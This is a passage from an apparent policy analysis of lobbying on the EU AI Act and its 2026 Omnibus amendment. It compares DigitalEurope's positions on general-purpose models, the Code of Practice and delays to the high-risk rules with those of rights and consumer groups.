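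Relying on the GDPR alone would carry another risk, because the Commission wants to loosen that law too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) warns that the proposed changes would let companies automate more decisions about credit. The two groups mainly blame the insurance lobby for this. They quote DigitalEurope on registration and delay but do not discuss its request on FRIAs.

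### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The bank could also build its own scoring tool on a general-purpose model from a company such as Google. DigitalEurope argued in its 2023 paper that the risk in such cases depends on how the model is used. The same model can power a customer-service chatbot or a tool for medical diagnosis, and its maker cannot foresee or control every product that others build with it. DigitalEurope concluded that deployers were "best positioned to comply with the full requirements", while makers should provide documentation and information, and contracts should settle the details.

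It accepted some duties for makers, as long as these were "high-level, indicative" and limited to risks that the maker controls. It also used "deployers" loosely, since a company that builds and sells a hiring product based on someone else's model is a provider, not a deployer.

The argument holds for many risks, since Google cannot know that a bank will reject everyone who scores below 40. But some flaws come from the model's training. If a model has learned to associate certain names with unreliability, fifty companies that build credit or hiring tools on it may all inherit the flaw. These companies can test their own products but cannot examine the training data, so it would make more sense for the maker to fix the problem once.

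Schyns also argued that freeing the makers of the original models from responsibility "tears a massive hole in the regulation". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cites a Stanford study, which found that makers rarely disclosed enough about their models' data and computing power. Without this information, deployers cannot carry out the duties that DigitalEurope wanted them to have.

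DigitalEurope also wanted makers to share information, so the two sides were closer here than their language suggests. The weak point in DigitalEurope's position is its reliance on contracts, because a company with 20 employees has little power to negotiate with Microsoft. The secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign a letter against rules for general-purpose AI. The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms.

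The rights and consumer groups were mostly concerned with how many models the law would cover. EDRi's Sarah Chander, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, complained that the Parliament's position covered foundation models only "to a limited extent". AlgorithmWatch objected to a Spanish compromise that would have applied the stricter rules only to high-risk models and basic transparency duties to the rest. BEUC's *AI and Generative AI* (2023) raises the question of who is responsible when an AI system's output harms a consumer. In October 2023, Agence Europe reported BEUC's fear that only systems from very large companies would be adequately regulated. All three groups were reacting to the institutions' drafts. Access Now helped draft the 2021 declaration, which does not deal with general-purpose models.

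### Do DigitalEurope's two positions fit together?

On paper, the provider of a high-risk system assesses its risks, a bank that deploys it carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and whoever turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk product meets the full requirements.

DigitalEurope's reasons for the two positions are harder to reconcile. It rejected the FRIA, arguing that providers' assessments already protect people's rights. It rejected heavier duties for model makers, arguing that companies closer to the use understand the risks better. The vendor of a credit-scoring system knows that banks will score applicants with it, but not who lives in a particular bank's region or whether the staff ever overrule a score. DigitalEurope's second argument implies that the bank should assess the risks that depend on these facts. The two positions are compatible only if the DPIA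 does everything the FRIA does, which is not quite the case.

The 2021 declaration and DigitalEurope's case on general-purpose AI both rest on the premise that developers cannot foresee every use of a system. The declaration's signatories could still support duties for model makers without contradicting themselves, because they wanted deployers to have duties in addition to those of providers. The drawback is that two companies may examine the same risk.

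### Lobbying on general-purpose AI in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory published studies of the lobbying in February and November 2023. For both, it obtained lobbying papers and minutes through freedom-of-information requests and counted the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had declared. For the first study, Schyns also interviewed about a dozen insiders and experts. For the second, the group also counted meetings with senior Commission officials.

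| Declared meetings on AI | Total | Industry and trade associations | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs, January to October 2023 | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 87% | 12% |

The imbalance is clear, especially at the Commission, but the counts are incomplete. Most MEPs did not have to declare their meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. The counts also group companies with different interests, such as Siemens and Google, as "industry". Some critics also had good access. In the first count, BEUC had 18 meetings, second only to Google's 28, while EDRi had 11 and AlgorithmWatch nine.

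The documents are better evidence of what the companies wanted. In September 2023 Google wrote that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. *Byte by byte* focuses on individual companies and does not quote DigitalEurope.

Schyns quotes DigitalEurope as one of the business associations that pushed to exclude general-purpose AI from the law, but the quotation itself is milder. DigitalEurope said it was key to give "the right responsibilities to the right actor", with flexibility to settle this by contract. That would suit the makers by moving duties down the supply chain, but it does not amount to asking for no rules.

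Both American companies and European start-ups lobbied. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory describes how Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha pressured the French and German governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

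*Byte by byte* came out that month and concluded that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements it opposed. That conclusion was premature, because the negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. Makers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

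The Act's requirements for ordinary general-purpose models are close to the information-sharing that DigitalEurope wanted, but they are legally binding and include copyright rules that it had opposed. Makers of these models do not have to assess risks to fundamental rights, so BEUC had reason to worry about a law that put strict duties only on the largest companies.

### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details of these duties to a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen experts began drafting it in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025). In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a study of the process, drawing on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders.

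Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes dedicated workshops where model makers met the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That may have been true of attendance at the large meetings, but the developers had better access to the drafters.

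The makers would have to apply the Code, so there was a practical reason to consult them closely. They could also refuse to sign it, which gave them leverage that no rights group had.

The study's most specific finding is that Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that makers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or worked from a shared text, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters had their own reasons, including that such risks arise more clearly in finished systems. DigitalEurope had made a similar argument in 2023, but the study does not mention it.

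The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others replied to the drafters in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission. They argued that risks to fundamental rights also depend on how makers train and fine-tune a model. In their view, makers have to assess systemic risks even if other companies are legally required to assess the same ones. EDRi, BEUC, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and LobbyControl did not sign the letter.

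Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also criticised the consultants who helped organise the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the two groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consultants included Wavestone, which had won a Microsoft partner award, and CEPS, which had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Both had also worked on the 2021 cost study. A professor of public management told the watchdogs that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments, which could influence a draft, but Kroet's report does not show that they altered the text.

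The final Code of July 2025 partly reversed this by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, called the result "more balanced" than the drafts but still thought it favoured the private sector.

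### When does fine-tuning make a deployer a provider?

Many companies fine-tune general-purpose models by training them further on their own data, as a law firm might with a few thousand contracts. In June 2025 DigitalEurope asked legislators to specify that a deployer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its changes are substantial and produce a new model with general-purpose capabilities. It warned that companies might otherwise avoid these models for fear of taking on duties meant for Google or OpenAI.

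The request is reasonable, and granting it would not exempt the law firm from the high-risk rules if the firm used the model to screen job applicants. The Commission addressed much of the concern in guidelines published in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, a threshold very few companies will come near.

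None of the five groups appears to have opposed DigitalEurope's request, which fits their view that the original maker should carry the main responsibility for a model. In March 2025, before DigitalEurope's paper, federations of writers, translators and journalists criticised lighter rules for fine-tuning, objecting that the Code's third draft gave "unfounded privileges" to small companies and to those that modify existing models (EWC, CEATL and EFJ, 2025). Measuring changes by computing power also creates a safety problem, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

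## Should the high-risk rules have been delayed?

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. By mid-2025, the harmonised standards were not expected to be ready in time. DigitalEurope and much of industry wanted to postpone the rules, while the rights and consumer groups wanted to keep the dates.

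### DigitalEurope's 12-month rule

In June 2025 DigitalEurope asked legislators to replace the fixed dates with an automatic rule, under which companies would have to meet each requirement from 12 months after the relevant standard was published.

The standards were due in August 2025. DigitalEurope cited internal estimates from JTC 21, the European committee drafting them, that the first might arrive in mid-2026 and the last in December 2026. On that timetable, the last requirements would have applied in December 2027, 16 months late.

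Twelve months was a reasonable request, since the official plan had also left a year between the standards and the first duties. It was more modest than the 48-month transition DigitalEurope requested in 2023, which would have lasted until August 2028 if counted from the Act's entry into force.

Delaying the high-risk requirements until standards were ready was a problem mainly because the delay had no final date. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can write itself when standards are late or inadequate. It argued that these specifications discourage companies from investing in standards. But if both changes were made, a requirement whose standard never appeared would never apply, and the Commission could do little about it.

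DigitalEurope cited the EU's Medical Devices Regulation as a precedent. Legislators postponed that regulation by a year in 2020 and have since granted further extensions. DigitalEurope thought an automatic rule would avoid such improvised delays. Opponents could cite the same history as evidence that one postponement leads to another.

### Who else wanted a delay?

Poland, which then held the Council presidency, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism at a ministers' meeting on 6 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. DigitalEurope and AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, both demanded a 12-month delay. In July the chief executives of more than 40 companies called for a two-year pause.

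Meta wanted a pause for another reason. In a passage quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, it said a pause would provide time for "meaningful reforms" of the Act. Rewriting the law would probably change the duties it imposes, whereas waiting for the standards to be finished might only postpone them. The rights groups suspected that many companies wanted a delay so that the law could be rewritten.

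### The open letters of 2025

On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individuals wrote to three members of the Commission to oppose any delay. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025) lists the drafters as BEUC, EDRi, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory also signed, but LobbyControl is not on the list. The letter, which EDRi published as *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), attributes the calls for a delay to "parts of industry" and does not mention DigitalEurope.

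The signatories feared that a limited change would become a broader one. They pointed to the Commission's first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, which in their view had weakened the laws it was meant to simplify and had led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. They also complained that the Commission had withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI and had still not set up the advisory forum that the AI Act requires. They wrote that the Commission should carry out a comprehensive impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation before proposing any changes.

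The groups opposing a delay did not explain how a small company was supposed to comply in August 2026 without standards. Standards are voluntary, and DigitalEurope itself acknowledged that companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways. But the alternatives usually take more work, which is hardest on small firms.

Agence Europe reported that 31 organisations, including EDRi and Article 19, repeated the demand on 23 September. epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, an open letter from the same campaign, focuses on national authorities, many of which governments had not yet appointed or funded. The Commission would soon give this problem as one reason for delay, but the groups wanted governments to fix it by the original date. A November letter extended their opposition to the whole digital package, including the planned changes to data protection law.

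### Why were the standards late?

The July letter says industry actors are "mainly responsible for delaying this process". DigitalEurope blamed the novelty of the task. It argued that the Act's requirements reflect European priorities, so the drafters could not simply adapt international standards and had to write many from scratch. In February 2026 DigitalEurope added that work "could only begin in earnest after adoption of the AI Act".

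The late start is only a partial explanation. The Commission adopted its request for standards in 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. Still, the drafters were working from a text that legislators kept changing, so they may have had to redo some of the work.

The timetable kept slipping after the text was final. In June 2025, the committee still estimated internally that the full set would arrive by December 2026. In a November 2025 report cited by DigitalEurope, the committee expected only a limited number by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027.

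Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee's members, and civil society only a small share. This is good evidence that industry can influence what the standards require, but it does not show that industry slowed them down. Committees can be slow because members disagree or have other jobs. The signatories would have needed minutes or drafts to show deliberate stalling, and their letter cites none.

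Companies also had reason to want the standards quickly, since following a standard is usually the easiest way to comply. DigitalEurope's 12-month rule would have weakened that incentive, because each month of delay in the committee would have postponed the duties by a month.

DigitalEurope accepted part of the responsibility. In its June 2025 paper, it called timely standards "a shared responsibility between industry and the Commission", and in November it said the extra time would "allow us to finalise" them (DigitalEurope, 2025). The evidence supports shared responsibility, but not the letter's claim that industry was mainly to blame.

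### What does a delay postpone?

Suppose a company starts selling a credit-scoring system in March 2027. Under the original dates, the system would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start. Now that the rules have been postponed to December 2027, it doesn't have to meet them at launch and may not have to later either. The Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, and according to the EU's amending law, the company can keep selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

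For some products, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. How many products are affected depends on how often companies redesign their software and which changes count as significant. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) opposes both this longer grace period and the delay itself. The grace period is the more serious problem because it rewards companies for launching products just before the deadline.

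The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard. A bank can identify the groups at risk from its credit scoring, as a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) requires, without waiting for JTC 21's standards. Read literally, DigitalEurope's June 2025 proposal would have postponed only "essential requirements for which harmonised standards are being developed". The adopted law also postpones deployers' duties, including the FRIA.

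Legislators could have kept the original date for some of these duties. The assessments might have lacked detail at first, because the bank relies on documentation that its supplier would not yet have had to provide. But some protection would have started in 2026. The July letter did not suggest this compromise, since its signatories opposed any delay.

### From the Commission's proposal to the adopted law

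In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the dates for the high-risk rules to the available support, citing the lack of standards and guidance and the late appointment of authorities. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that enough support was in place, and to Annex I systems 12 months after. Without that decision, they would apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

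CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade association, objected that six months was too short and that the variable dates created legal uncertainty. DigitalEurope called the link to standards "conceptually sound" but wanted December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. It also now counted its 12 months from a standard's formal citation, which comes after publication. The trade associations had asked for dates that depended on standards, but the Commission's version could only bring the deadlines forward, so fixed dates suited them better.

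In February 2026 DigitalEurope asked legislators to split the omnibus proposal so that they could pass the delay quickly and take more time over the other changes. It argued that the approaching deadline would force them to accept a weak reform. EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39, but legislators planned to finish the omnibus in a few months. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), DigitalEurope called for "an honest review of the structural issues".

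The rights groups also complained about the rush. On 15 April 2026, according to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and EDRi, asked the EU institutions to reject the omnibus altogether. The letter, which Amnesty International also published as *Open Letter*, says that the Commission produced no impact assessment, held no adequate consultation and went far beyond technical changes. BEUC and LobbyControl are not listed as signatories, and BEUC instead sent negotiators recommendations for improving the omnibus.

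The lack of an impact assessment is a stronger argument against the other changes than against the delay. Nobody disputed that the standards were late, and a full assessment might have lasted beyond August 2026. But an assessment could have compared a shorter delay with a longer one, or estimated how many systems companies would keep outside the rules by launching them early.

The split DigitalEurope proposed would have partly addressed the groups' complaint by allowing more scrutiny of the other changes. It would also have given DigitalEurope another chance to remove duties the groups wanted to keep, such as fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs).

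Legislators kept the package together but set fixed dates. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

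| Version | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| DigitalEurope, 2023 (48 months from entry into force) | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| DigitalEurope, June 2025 | By December 2027, if the standards arrived as estimated | Through each sector's own law |
| Commission, November 2025 | Six months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
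| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

DigitalEurope had less success with the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. DigitalEurope wanted 12 months, and wanted the extension to cover deployers and other transparency duties too. Legislators shortened the period to four months, so providers of those systems have had to comply since 2 December 2026.

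The dates adopted for the high-risk rules are those DigitalEurope requested in February. After the May deal, DigitalEurope celebrated the new treatment of machinery and regretted that medical devices had not received the same, but did not mention the delay. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that business unanimously welcomed the longer deadlines.

*EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the consumer federation BEUC, calls the delay "the most consequential change". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis with EDRi, Access Now and others, warns that powerful actors can now treat the period before a law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". That concern is reasonable, because the omnibus changed several duties before anyone had tried to comply with them.

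### Did the Commission copy DigitalEurope?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared passages from the Commission's proposals on AI and data protection with lobbying papers from technology companies and their associations. Two of the DigitalEurope passages they quote concern the AI Act. In one, DigitalEurope asks legislators to abolish registration, and in the other it asks for the 12-month rule.

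The comparison shows that DigitalEurope asked for these changes before the Commission moved in the same direction, but not that the Commission acted because of DigitalEurope. Poland's presidency and dozens of chief executives also wanted a delay, and the standards were late. The Commission would probably have proposed some postponement even without DigitalEurope's paper.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the package "closely mirrors" Big Tech's positions, but some of the similarities they cite are only partial. For example, Google's proposal and the Commission's text would both weaken people's right to see their own data, but on different grounds. Google proposed letting companies refuse requests that involve "disproportionate effort", while the Commission's text lets them refuse when someone abuses the right.

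A list of matches also leaves out the requests that failed. The table compares nine requests from DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper with the Commission's AI omnibus proposal.

| DigitalEurope's request | Did the Commission propose it? |
|---|---|
| Drop the compulsory template for monitoring systems after sale | Yes |
| Apply requirements 12 months after the standards | In part, with a shorter period for Annex III and final dates |
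| Abolish registration | In part, for exempted systems only |
| Exempt existing systems from transparency and general-purpose AI rules | In part, with six more months to mark AI-generated content |
| Move all Annex I products to Section B | No, though a separate proposal did so for medical devices |
| Replace FRIAs with data protection impact assessments | No |
| Abolish common specifications | No |
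| End authorities' access to source code | No |
| End national powers to impose extra measures on compliant systems | No |

The Commission rejected more of these requests than it accepted, but the delay, which affects every high-risk system, matters more than the monitoring template.

Better evidence of influence would be an internal draft that changed after a meeting with DigitalEurope, or minutes in which officials explain their choice. DigitalEurope does claim some influence. It wrote that the proposal on medical devices "reflects sustained industry advocacy", and its director general said of the machinery deal, "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry". But trade associations have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since their members pay for results, and both remarks are about the product rules rather than the delay.
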